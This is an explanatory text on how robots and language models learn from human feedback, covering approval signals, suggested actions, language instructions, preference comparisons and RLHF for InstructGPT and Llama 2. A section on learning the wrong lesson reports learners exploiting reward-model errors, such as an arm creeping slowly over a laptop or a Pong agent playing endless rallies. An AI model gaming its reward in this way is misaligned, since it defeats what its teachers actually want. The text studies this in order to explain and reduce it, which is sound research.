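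The researchers told participants at the start whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good", which may have encouraged them to judge the dog by its past behaviour. But the result shows that one teacher can praise an action that another disapproves of, even when both want the same thing.

MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the advantage function, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

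advantage of an action = expected return if the learner takes it now − expected return under its current policy

Both terms assume that the learner follows its current policy afterwards. Suppose that crossing the laptop is worth 1 to the owner, skirting its edge 2 and a wide detour 3. While the arm nearly always crosses, skirting has an advantage of about +1. Once the arm nearly always takes the detour, skirting has an advantage of about −1 and the detour about 0. A teacher who gives feedback in this way can gradually stop praising behaviour that the learner has mastered.

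Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the teacher's signal in place of the advantage:

change in the policy's weights = step size × signal × gradient of log P(action taken)

The gradient is the direction in which a small change in the weights raises the log probability of the action fastest. Approval moves the weights that way and disapproval moves them the opposite way.

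For the mug, the policy could have a single weight w and go around with probability e^w ÷ (1 + e^w), which is 0.5 at w = 0. The arm goes across and the owner signals −1. The gradient for going across is −0.5, so with a step size of 2 the weight rises by 2 × (−1) × (−0.5) = 1, and the probability of going around becomes 0.73. The arm then goes around and she signals +1. The gradient is now 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, so the weight rises by another 0.54 and the probability becomes 0.82.

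Suppose she has got used to good trips and gives the next one only +0.2. Under COACH, the probability of going around still rises slightly, to 0.83. Under TAMER, the prediction for going around falls from 0.75 to 0.475. If the arm once tried a trip that skirted the laptop and she gave it +1, that trip has a prediction of 0.5, so TAMER now prefers it. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a case in their robot experiments where TAMER unlearned a behaviour because praise for it faded.

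COACH makes a different mistake if the teacher keeps praising a passable trip, because any praise makes the action more likely. Its guarantee of reaching at least a local optimum assumes that feedback depends on the learner's actual policy, which a person can only estimate by watching. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) reports that COACH can behave suboptimally whether feedback is based on the policy, the reward or the advantage. The paper proposes a variant, E-COACH, and proves that it converges with each type of feedback.

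COACH also has to allow for the teacher's reaction time, so it credits feedback to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier. The right number depends on the task, and someone has to tune it before COACH can credit feedback to the right actions. MacGlashan and colleagues' robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, and a delay of six steps worked. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which adapts COACH to deep neural networks, used a delay of one step, which lasted just over a second.

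### What people do with a reward button

People also use approval for purposes that neither algorithm allows for. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. They could use the mouse to send her positive or negative messages of any strength and click on an object to show that a message was about it. The researchers described the messages to participants as feedback and told them that they could not tell Sophie what to do.

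Many tried anyway. Eight of them gave less than half of their object messages to the object Sophie had last used. In the clearest test, 15 of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or baking tray while it sat on the shelf in front of her. The recipe didn't call for leaving it there, so they must have meant that she should pick it up. The learning algorithm treated these messages as rewards for the current state, in which the object was still on the shelf. In interviews, some participants said that the object messages "didn't seem to work", and many gave up on them.

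The messages were also mostly positive, 69.8 per cent on average. Most participants leaned towards praise even in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was still acting more or less at random. Some said they thought she would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people may have given up on criticism because Sophie did not visibly react to it. This bias affects a learner that adds up approval. If each message counted as +1 or −1, 70 per cent praise would average +0.4 per message, and the learner would collect more approval by making the task last longer.

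Participants in this study sent more messages per action as training went on, apparently because they had noticed that the messages helped. This does not fit well with COACH's account, in which praise fades. Other researchers have seen feedback taper off, so a designer cannot count on either pattern. Thomaz and colleagues planned to give the next version of Sophie a separate mouse button for guidance and to have her undo an action after criticism, where possible. Despite the misunderstandings, all but one of the participants taught Sophie to bake the cake.

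### Suggesting the next action

The simplest way for a learner to use a suggested action is to carry it out. It can also treat suggestions as evidence and combine them with what it has learned from its own practice. Suppose the owner's suggestions are right 80 per cent of the time, and where the arm has to choose, she has suggested going around three times and going across once. With no other evidence, the probability that going around is right is 0.8² ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²), or 0.94. If, based on practice alone, the arm would go around 40 per cent of the time, multiplying the two sets of probabilities and rescaling gives 91 per cent. Her advice affects the choice of action directly and never enters the reward, so the arm cannot collect reward from it by going in circles.

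Researchers call these methods policy shaping but disagree about what the term covers. MacGlashan and colleagues use it for treating approval and disapproval as evidence about the right policy. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) apply it to suggested actions, which they point out can carry more information than approval. Choosing one of eight actions conveys three bits, while "right" or "wrong" conveys one.

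Bignold and colleagues compared the two kinds of advice in Mountain Car with 20 students with no machine learning experience. Ten could approve or disapprove of the car's last action, and the other ten could tell it to accelerate left or right next. The researchers explained the best strategy to everyone beforehand. Participants had half a second to press a key at each step, and could lengthen or shorten that time. They stopped when they thought the car had learned or when they got tired.

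People who suggested actions gave advice on more than twice as many steps as those who approved or disapproved, and their advice was almost twice as accurate, measured against the known best policy. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, the approvals and disapprovals must have been right only about half the time, roughly what pressing keys at random would achieve.

Bignold and colleagues think timing caused the gap. The best action in Mountain Car is usually the same from one step to the next, so a late "left" is still good advice. But an untrained car changes its action almost at random, so a late "wrong" may be applied to an action that was right. If so, the gap should shrink in slower tasks like Tetris. A richer signal cannot explain the gap, because participants in both groups had just two keys. Approval was again skewed towards praise, at 66 per cent.

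The evidence on persistence is weaker. People who suggested actions gave advice almost twice as often, relative to their opportunities, but with ten people in each group the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). So could the difference in their impression that the car followed their advice better (p = 0.1146). The paper calls both differences significant, but only because it sets the threshold at exactly 0.1146 instead of the usual 0.05.

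A teacher who suggests an action has to know the right one. Someone watching a robot with 58 joints may see that it is about to drop a plate without knowing which joint should turn. She can still disapprove, or say "careful with that plate", and leave the details to the robot.

### When telling works better than showing

A sentence can convey a rule that would take many examples to show. Two papers titled *Show or Tell?* measured when this helps, using games in which one person taught another.

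In the 2020 paper *Show or Tell?*, learners had eight seconds per round to steer a robot and collect objects worth between −10 and 10 points. They saw each object's shape and colour but not its value. Circles added points and squares subtracted them, with colour determining how many, while triangles were worth nothing. Teachers saw the values, and half of them also saw the shapes and colours. After each of ten rounds, teachers either sent chat messages or played the same round again while the learner watched. The averages cover 164 pairs and 111 people who played alone.

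| Who taught, and what they saw | Learner's average final score |
|---|---|
| Chat, teacher saw shapes and colours | 100 |
| Demonstration, teacher saw shapes and colours | 98 |
| Demonstration, teacher saw only the values | 105 |
| Chat, teacher saw only the values | 59 |
| Nobody, player saw shapes and colours | 59 |
| Nobody, player saw the values | 168 |

Chat from a teacher who could not see the shapes and colours was no better than having no teacher. These teachers wrote things like "top left corner is the best", which didn't help in the next round because the objects were in different places. Demonstrators collected the best objects they could, and this worked whatever they saw. A robot's owner often has the same problem as these chat teachers, because she doesn't know what its camera picks up or how its software divides the scene into objects.

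When teacher and learner shared a view, chat and demonstration led to similar scores, but the learners learned different things. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to learn the broad rule that circles are good. Only learners whose chat teachers shared their view gave the right weight to the most valuable combination of shape and colour. The experiment did not compare how much of the teacher's time each method took, since demonstrations lasted eight seconds and chat had no time limit.

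*Show or Tell?* (2023) varied the complexity of its rules. Its objects came in two colours and two shapes and were either solid or hollow, which makes eight kinds, each worth +1 or −1. A simple rule might make all blue objects worth +1. An intermediate rule might give that value to solid pink and hollow blue objects, and the hardest rules involved all three features. In the first experiment, 208 pairs of people played ten rounds, and the learners then gave the value of each kind of object.

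Language worked better than demonstration overall, and its advantage grew with the complexity of the rule. The paper's fitted model implies that the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with language as with demonstration for the simplest rules, and about 3.6 times as high for the hardest. People who learned from demonstrations tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one. For example, a learner who watched a teacher collect mostly triangles might conclude that all triangles are good and everything else is bad.

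The second experiment, with 568 people, tested why language did better. The researchers hid the colours, shapes and fills from half the teachers, who could see only where the good objects were. These teachers could no longer write "hollow blue" and had to refer to individual objects. They wrote more, but their learners did much worse. Even with the simplest rules, these learners scored lower than those who watched demonstrations. Hiding the features did not noticeably affect demonstrations. The advantage of language therefore seems to have come from words for general categories.

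The players also rated the game's difficulty. With rules of intermediate complexity, teachers who demonstrated found the game easy, but their learners found it hard. When teachers used language, both found it easy if they shared the features and hard otherwise. Demonstrating therefore saves the teacher effort by leaving the learner to work out the rule, and a machine may need many more examples than a person to do that.

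These people had a lifetime's experience of a common language. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023) removed that advantage by training neural networks to teach each other from scratch. A teacher network was given the number of points each colour and shape was worth. It could send a student either ten initially meaningless symbols from a vocabulary of 80 or two examples of good choices. On new sets of values, demonstration worked better with three colours and three shapes, but language worked better with four or more of each. Language's lead grew as colours and shapes were added, because students taught by demonstration did steadily worse.

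Yu and colleagues also made some teachers less competent by training them on fewer of the possible sets of values. When teachers trained on only 5 per cent of the sets, students who learned from demonstrations did no better than chance, while those who received messages still did well above it. The teacher in one such run used only two different messages, which must have conveyed something general about which objects were good. But each pair needed 128,000 practice games to invent a usable language, a step that people teaching each other can skip.

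### What the learner must already know

In all these games, the learners could already move around and pick things up, and lacked only a rule. But a learner driver told to let the clutch out slowly can understand every word and still stall the car. The 2023 paper *Show or Tell?* notes that people still teach dance, sport, cooking and surgery by demonstration, although these fields have large specialised vocabularies.

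An instruction therefore takes the teacher little effort only if the learner can connect the words to what it perceives and carry out the movement they call for. For a long time machines could do neither. An early program that took advice about a card game needed that advice written in the programming language Lisp. In 2009, Knox and Stone still described many advice systems as inaccessible to non-technical users because the teacher had to write code.

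Language models have removed much of that obstacle. They can turn an instruction into a reward function, as GPT-4 did in Eureka, and the robot then practises until it finds the movement. This saves the teacher from demonstrating but requires a simulator or a lot of real practice. A model can also turn an instruction into a goal or a series of steps for a robot that already has the necessary skills. Hi Robot, which Physical Intelligence published in 2025, uses two models. The first takes in camera images and a request, such as making a vegetarian sandwich, and produces a short command for the next step. The second turns that command into arm movements.

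Human operators still had to demonstrate the movements by remote control, and the training data included labels for the individual steps. A language model then wrote requests that could have led to those steps, so people didn't have to. It is much easier to select an existing skill with a description than to create a new one. EgoScale, for example, also takes a description of the task as input, but it still needed demonstrations of each test task.

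How much human time it takes to teach a robot through language therefore depends on who trains its skills. Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot needs 100 one-minute demonstrations for each of 50 commands, or about 83 hours in total. A single owner would not find it worthwhile to spend that long just to be able to say "go around the laptop". If the manufacturer records the demonstrations once for 1,000 owners, the work comes to five minutes per owner, and each later instruction takes an owner a few seconds.

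Spoken corrections work in the same way. In Yell At Your Robot, a 2024 system from Stanford and Berkeley, one policy chooses short instructions in words and another carries them out. When the robot makes a mistake, a person can say something like "move a bit to the left", and her words replace the first policy's instruction. The system also saves her corrections and later retrains the first policy to give the same instructions itself in similar situations. She doesn't need to touch the robot or know how to drive it, unlike someone who pushes the arm aside or takes over the controls. But her words only change which instruction the robot follows, so telling it to tilt a full mug gently will not help if nobody has shown it how.

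Words also leave quantities open. "Keep the coffee away from the laptop" does not specify how far, and the owner would find the distance as hard to quantify in a sentence as in a reward function.

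## Preference comparisons: choosing the better of two behaviours

The mug's owner doesn't have to give the right distance as a number if she can compare recordings of two trips and choose the better one. The learner infers from many such choices how much clearance she wants and how much delay she will accept to get it.

### From choices to a reward model

Researchers had trained learners on human comparisons before 2017, but only on fairly simple tasks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, extended the method to deep neural networks, and later work has largely kept their procedure:

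1. The learner practises with its current policy, and a program records what it does.
2. The program cuts two short clips from the recordings and shows them to the teacher. She picks the better one, calls it a tie, or answers that she can't tell.
3. The program fits a reward model to all her answers so far.
4. The learner practises again, now trying to maximise the reward model's score.

These steps repeat and overlap, so the teacher keeps answering while the learner practises. The clips in the 2017 experiments lasted one to two seconds. Longer clips gave more information per answer but less per second of film. With very short clips, people needed a moment just to understand what was happening.

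The reward model gives every step of a clip a score, and the clip's total is the sum. The totals predict the teacher's choice:

P(A preferred) = exp(total of A) ÷ [exp(total of A) + exp(total of B)]

This is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. It is the formula for noisily rational choice with two options and β absorbed into the scores. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one will beat the other.

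To fit the reward model, the program adjusts its weights to reduce

loss = − sum over all comparisons of [m × log P(A preferred) + (1 − m) × log P(B preferred)]

where m is 1 if the teacher picked A, 0 if she picked B and ½ if she called it a tie. The program leaves out pairs that she couldn't judge.

Suppose an untrained reward model gives a total of 0.5 to a clip of the arm crossing the laptop and 0.2 to a clip of it going around. It therefore predicts a 0.43 probability that the owner will pick the trip around. She does, and the comparison adds −log 0.43, or 0.85, to the loss. Training raises the scores of the steps in the clip she chose and lowers those in the other. Once the total for the trip around is 1 higher than the other, the predicted probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31.

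People sometimes press the wrong key even when the better clip is obvious. If the totals differ by 10, the formula gives this a chance of about 1 in 22,000, and a single slip adds 10 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that one answer in ten is chosen at random. This keeps the predicted probability of any answer at 5 per cent or more, so a slip adds at most 3 to the loss.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" asked people to compare clips rather than score each one, and found that people compare clips more consistently than they score them. On simulated robot tasks, reward models also learned much better from comparisons than from the clips' true scores, probably because the size of the scores varied so much.

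### Teaching a backflip

The best-known result concerns Hopper, a simulated robot consisting of a single jointed leg. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip with that body, and it is hard to see how to write a reward for one, but a person can easily tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip. Christiano and colleagues answered 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour, or under four seconds each. Hopper learned to flip, land upright and flip again. With 800 comparisons, also in under an hour, they taught another simulated robot to move forward on one leg.

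A follow-up, *Preference Transformer* (2023), taught Hopper a double backflip using 300 human answers. This required a different kind of reward model, one that took in the sequence of movements. A model that scores each moment separately cannot count rotations, and an agent trained on one failed to learn the trick.

Christiano and colleagues also tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games whose reward functions they hid from the learner. People, mostly contractors, gave 700 answers per robot task and 5,500 per game. The contractors typically took three to five seconds per answer and between half an hour and five hours for a whole task. With 700 answers, the learner did nearly as well on the robot tasks as it did with the real reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient to just as efficient as answers from a program that looked up the hidden reward. On one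 task they were better, because the instructions asked people to favour a robot that was standing upright.

Results on the games were mixed. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than the same kind of learner trained on the game's own score. An agent that steers at random seldom overtakes another car and so seldom scores, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards passing one. On the robot tasks, each result from human answers comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

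The contractors judged clips by written instructions rather than by their own taste. They were told, for example, that Hopper should above all move to the right, and that height should decide between clips that were roughly equal on that. For the Atari games, they were asked to play for five minutes before judging. Somebody had therefore already worked out what counted as good, and that work is part of the set-up. The backflip is a better test of teaching without a known reward, but the people who taught it were experts who knew how the algorithm worked.

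### At most one bit per answer

A comparison is quick to answer, but the answer contains very little information. In information theory, the unit of information is the bit, which is the amount in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers.

Singling out one of 1,024 equally likely reward functions takes ten bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and so at least ten perfect answers.

If the teacher gives the right answer with probability p, an answer carries at most

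1 + p × log₂ p + (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p) bits

At p = 0.73, which is the Bradley-Terry prediction when two totals differ by 1, this is about 0.159 bits. The learner still needs ten bits, which takes at least 10 ÷ 0.159, or about 63, questions on average. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of accuracy, with the teacher's time at four seconds per answer.

| Answers that are right | Information per answer | Answers needed for 1,024 candidates | Teacher's time |
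|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 10 | 40 seconds |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 19 | just over a minute |
| 73% | 0.16 bits | 63 | 4 minutes |
| 60% | 0.03 bits | 344 | 23 minutes |
| 50% | none | no number is enough | |

The number of answers needed grows slowly with the number of candidates. A million candidates take 20 perfect answers, only twice as many as a thousand. Hopper needed far more because its reward model was a neural network with thousands of adjustable weights and the clips from its practice were far from ideal questions.

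Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, acknowledges that comparisons provide information "in small increments", so a robot may need more of them than it would demonstrations. His group has tried several ways to get more information from each question. People can say how much better one trip is than another, or whether they would like more or less of something, such as speed. They can also watch a single trip and comment on it. He reports that learning from such comments was almost twice as fast as learning from comparisons, partly because people had only one trip to watch.

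A program can also guess most of the answers. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a model trained on video of everyday human activities to measure how similar two clips are. Their program matches thousands of unlabelled clips to the few that a teacher has compared, and uses the matches to guess which of those clips she would prefer. Without these guesses, a standard method needed roughly 50 to 100 of the teacher's answers on simulated walking tasks, and about 1,000 on tasks such as opening a door, to do as well as with the real reward. With them, ten answers were enough for the door. Each answer still gives at most one bit, and the extra information comes from the video model.

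### Choosing which two trips to show

A robot can save the teacher time by asking better questions. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), by Bıyık and colleagues, builds on a rule that selects the pair of trips with the highest information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about her answer − average uncertainty about her answer if the robot knew what she wanted

Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to the owner caring about the laptop and to her caring only about speed. It could show her a trip across the laptop and a slower one around it. She will choose the slower trip 95 per cent of the time if she cares about the laptop, and 5 per cent of the time if she cares only about speed. Her two choices are equally likely overall, so the robot's uncertainty about which she will make is 1 bit. Knowing what she cares about would reduce that uncertainty to 0.29 bits. Her answer is therefore expected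 to give the robot 0.71 bits of information about what she cares about.

A choice between two almost identical trips teaches the robot nothing, because the teacher would be guessing, and the robot couldn't predict her answer any better if it knew what she wanted. A choice between a fast trip around the laptop and a slow one across it is easy for her, but it also teaches the robot nothing, because she would give the same answer whichever of the two preferences she had. Information gain therefore favours questions that the teacher can answer easily but the robot cannot predict. An older rule, volume removal, selects questions where either answer would rule out as much as possible, which can lead to near-identical pairs. Bıyık says that information gain made learning ten times as data-efficient as earlier methods. His group also gave people an "about the same" button and worked out when the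 robot should stop asking.

Christiano and colleagues used a cruder method. They trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and showed people the pairs on which the three disagreed most. In some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random.

Pairs that are hard to compare are a practical problem as well as a mathematical one. *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning*, a review of 35 papers by Booth, Sharma and colleagues, cites evidence that people cannot state a preference when the difference is too small to notice or both behaviours are about equally good. It also cites a finding that independently chosen behaviours are hard to compare side by side. One remedy is to start both policies in the same situation and show the point where they act differently. The clips in the 2017 experiments generally began in different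 situations, and contractors were told to judge only what happened in the clip.

All of these methods need good trips to choose from, and a robot that moves at random may never produce two whose comparison would show what the person wants. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore draws several hypotheses about the person's preferences, plans the best trip for each, and picks the most informative pair. It also rearranges the simulated scene, because if the laptop is in a far corner of the table, every sensible trip will avoid it, and the person's choice won't show whether they care about keeping away from it.

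They tested this with 25 people on two tasks. The first was to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table without passing over electronics. In the second, a delivery robot had to avoid asphalt roads. Each person answered six questions per task with each of three methods: theirs, one that showed random trips in random scenes, and one that showed variations on the trip that currently seemed best. Participants also filled in NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task was. The table gives medians. Accuracy is the correlation between the learned reward and the one participants had been asked to teach.

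| Measure | CRED | Random trips and scenes | Variations on the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, coffee task | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy, delivery task | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| "It was easy to choose", from 1 to 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The difference in accuracy between CRED and random trips on the coffee task was not statistically significant, despite the gap between the medians. Six answers carry at most six bits, which was enough here because the coffee reward had four weights and two of them were much larger than the others. The participants were teaching a preference the researchers had given them. People with preferences of their own may be less sure what they want, and the list of features may leave out something they care about. The method saves human time by using more computing, because the program has to plan trips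 for many hypotheses in many scenes before each question.

### Real people and scripted teachers

Because asking people hundreds of questions for every version of an algorithm is expensive, researchers often use a scripted teacher, a program that looks up a benchmark's hidden reward and picks the clip with more of it. B-Pref, a set of tests from 2021, gives such programs some human flaws. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) lists these as random choices, too much weight on the end of a clip, accidental mistakes, skipped questions and ties. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds errors that depend on what happens in the clip, but leaves measuring how often people make them to future work.

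Even a few wrong answers from the teacher can severely impair learning. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated arm to press a button. An agent with access to the real reward succeeded every time. When a scripted teacher got 10 per cent of its answers wrong, a standard preference method succeeded in only 16 per cent of attempts, and when 15 per cent were wrong, it succeeded in 2.3 per cent. Cao and colleagues instead started with a rough written reward, such as one for moving the hand closer to the object, and used the comparisons to correct it. This raised the success rate to 99 per cent with 10 per cent wrong answers and to 46 per cent with 15 per cent.

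Answers from real people can differ a lot from scripted ones. Luu and colleagues used human answers for one simulated hopping task because scripted ones, even in large numbers, were ineffective with the methods they compared. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that human answers about a simulated hand manipulating a pen contradicted the benchmark's reward in 60 per cent of cases in one dataset and 55 per cent in another. The paper calls these answers exceptionally noisy and attributes its method's weak results on the task to them.

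Noise is an odd explanation for people contradicting the reward 60 per cent of the time, however, because a teacher who paid no attention would do so only about half the time. Unless the dataset was so small that the excess arose by chance, people must have preferred something that the reward didn't measure, or even penalised. Cao and colleagues also note that people don't judge a clip by its total reward alone. Five volunteers gave 400 answers for their window-opening task with each clip's score on the screen for reference, which probably brought their choices closer to the reward.

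The most detailed case is *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025), in which a small quadrotor learned to fly continuous vertical loops. One person compared 1,064 pairs of simulator clips and gave 1,000 usable answers. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The same person had written a reward by hand for this manoeuvre, but their answers agreed with it only 60.7 per cent of the time, leaving out ties. The policy trained on the answers flew the loops on a real drone, and the same method taught the drone a vertical figure of eight, for which nobody had written a reward.

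Merk and colleagues conclude that the written reward misses qualities people care about, such as smoothness and timing. This is plausible and fits the trouble practitioners have writing rewards. But the clips lasted only 1.25 seconds, and the study did not measure how often the annotator would give the same answer to the same pair twice. Without that figure, we can't distinguish a difference in taste from inconsistency. The distinction affects how much work to ask of the teacher, because more answers can average out inconsistency but will only confirm a taste for graceful movement.

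Teachers also can't judge aspects of a behaviour that are hidden from them. Merk and colleagues note that an annotator sees the drone's path but not the energy it uses, and that the camera angle affects the annotator's impression. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties for large motor forces from their robot tasks for a similar reason. A robot arm trained this way might carry the mug gracefully while straining its joints or gripping the handle too hard.

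### Learning the wrong lesson

A teacher's choices usually have more than one possible explanation. Suppose that in the first 50 pairs the owner compares, the trips around the laptop are also the slow ones. A reward model that gives slow trips higher scores will predict her answers just as well as one that gives higher scores for keeping clear of the laptop. The learner may then get a high score by moving slowly across the keyboard. Because it searches for the behaviour that scores best, it tends to find behaviours that the reward model overrates.

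When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training on the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The early clips came from an untrained player, so they presumably contained many missed balls and few winning shots. In a version of Enduro where the goal was to stay level with other cars, the agent did well much of the time but faltered when the background changed. Too few answers can also cause errors. When Luu and colleagues taught a real robot arm to lift a banana, a reward model fitted only to the teacher's five answers gave high scores to part of a failed attempt.

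New comparisons can correct such mistakes. Once the owner sees the arm creeping over the keyboard, she will prefer almost any other trip, and her choices will no longer fit a preference for slowness. So she can't give all her answers in one sitting. On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of the comparisons before training began and spread the rest over the whole run, collecting them less often as it went on. Their contractors signed up for time slots and sometimes had to wait for the program to produce new clips, so an hour's worth of answers may take a teacher longer than an hour.

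### The practice behind the answers

The method needs few answers from people because the learner practises so much. Each Atari agent trained for 50 million steps, or over 900 hours of play at 15 steps per second, and the contractors judged only about half a per cent of it. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a day's computing cost about 25 dollars and five hours of labelling, at the American minimum wage, cost about 36 dollars. They concluded that reducing the number of answers much further would gain little.

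That conclusion depends on having a simulator. The drone trained for 30 million simulated steps, which would take 167 hours of flying at the 50 commands per second that the real drone receives. Most of the early flights would have ended in a crash. A mug-carrying arm that practised for the same number of hours would make 5,000 two-minute trips, and someone would have to clean up spills after many of them.

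A learner can avoid most of this practice if it already has recordings to learn from. Luu and colleagues first drove the arm by keyboard through 50 attempts at the banana task and 50 at opening a drawer, about half of which succeeded. A teacher then gave five answers for the banana and ten for the drawer, and their program predicted the answers for thousands of other pairs. The resulting policies succeeded in eight of ten attempts with the banana and seven of ten with the drawer. Behavioural cloning of the same recordings led to two successes with the banana and four with the drawer, while a reward model fitted to the teacher's answers alone led to five on each task. Ten attempts are too few to be sure that eight is better than five. The answers can hardly have taken more than a few minutes, so nearly all the human time must have gone into driving the arm.

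## Language models: writing a good answer or judging one

A language model also has a policy. Its state is the text so far, its action is the next token (a word or part of one), and a whole answer is a trajectory. A person can demonstrate by writing the answer she wants the model to give, or she can compare two answers the model has written. Neither requires her to move a robot, so the main demands on her are time and skill. Writing a clear explanation of compound interest takes longer than reading two, and many people who can tell which of the two is clearer could not have written either.

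### From GPT-3 to InstructGPT

OpenAI's GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, which is different from doing what a user asks. When researchers asked it in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote more requests for stories. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how the company turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors. The training had three stages:

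1. Contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, the requests that people type into a model. GPT-3 then learned to predict these answers token by token. This is behavioural cloning, which language-model developers call supervised fine-tuning.
2. Contractors ranked several machine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings.
3. The model practised on about 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to raise the reward model's score.

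Each ranking covered four to nine answers, which gives 6 to 36 pairs, so 33,000 prompts produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. The pairs in a ranking overlap, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated comparisons could. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so ranking them gives at most 18.5 bits, about half the maximum from 36 unrelated comparisons. But the contractor reads only nine answers to make the ranking, and would have to read 72 to make the unrelated comparisons, so the ranking can give about four times as much information per answer read.

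In the third stage, the model maximises

reward model's score − β × log(probability of the answer now ÷ its probability after stage 1)

Here β sets the size of a penalty for drifting from the model trained on written answers. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was under that model loses 2.3β points. The penalty makes it harder for the new model to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

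Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. They also preferred its answers about 73 per cent of the time to those of the stage 1 model, which was the same size but had learned only from written answers. This second result is more useful for comparing the two forms of teaching. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model had not merely learned its own teachers' quirks.

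This result does not show that rankings are the better use of a contractor's hour, because InstructGPT learned from both written answers and rankings, and Ouyang and colleagues did not test what the same hours of extra writing would have achieved. The rankings also depended on the written answers, since most of the answers that contractors ranked came from models trained in stage 1. Training the largest model through practice (reinforcement learning) took about 12 times as much computation as training it on written answers alone, though both took far less than creating GPT-3.

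### Fifty comparisons for every written answer

According to *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta's researchers initially preferred written answers to comparisons because each written answer contains more information. Their results improved when they set aside millions of examples from outside datasets and paid for a smaller number of carefully written ones. They then examined 180 examples by hand and found that the model's own answers were often as good as the annotators'. So they stopped at 27,540 written answers and put their effort into comparisons, collecting 1,418,091, or about 51 for each written answer.

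Touvron and colleagues give two reasons why judging worked better. The first is that even skilled annotators vary a lot in how they write, and a model that imitates them also learns from their worst answers. Comparisons teach the reward model to give those answers low scores. The second is that imitation limits the model to what the best annotators can write, while people can judge work they could not produce.

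Both reasons are plausible, but they come from the developers' experience rather than a controlled experiment. Touvron and colleagues also call their approach cost-effective without giving prices or hours. The average answer in their comparisons had 234 tokens, so two answers come to around 350 words, which take about a minute and a half to read. By this rough estimate, 1.4 million comparisons take about 35,000 hours, not counting the time annotators spent writing the prompts. If a written answer takes 15 minutes, an invented figure, then 27,540 of them take about 6,900 hours. The comparisons would therefore take about five times as long in total, even though each one takes a tenth of the time.

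Comparing text takes much longer than comparing robot clips, which Christiano and colleagues' contractors judged in three to five seconds. Meta's annotators also had to keep supplying comparisons, in weekly batches, because a reward model trained on answers from an old version of the language model becomes inaccurate when the new version writes differently.

Meta combined the two forms of teaching by using these comparisons to select demonstrations. For each prompt, the model generated several answers, and Meta trained it to imitate the one scored highest by a reward model trained on the comparisons. Annotators did not have to write these demonstrations.

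### Why judging might be easier to learn

A person may find it easier to judge an answer than to write one, but a machine still has to learn from those judgements, which could be hard. The case for judging is stronger if it is also easier for a machine to learn to recognise a good answer than to produce one.

Checking a route through a maze, for example, only requires seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) call this difference a generation-verification gap and use it to explain a puzzle about reward models.

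The puzzle is that developers can do without a reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the policy learns from the comparisons directly. Each answer has an implied score:

score = α × log(probability under the new policy ÷ probability under the starting policy)

The number α sets the scale of the scores, and training adjusts the policy until they predict people's choices. If α = 1 and training makes the chosen answer twice as likely as it was at the start and the rejected one half as likely, their scores differ by 1.39. The predicted chance that a person prefers the chosen answer is then 80 per cent. A separate reward model is fitted to the same human choices, so it adds no information about what people want. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, training directly on the choices and training through a reward model lead to the same policy.

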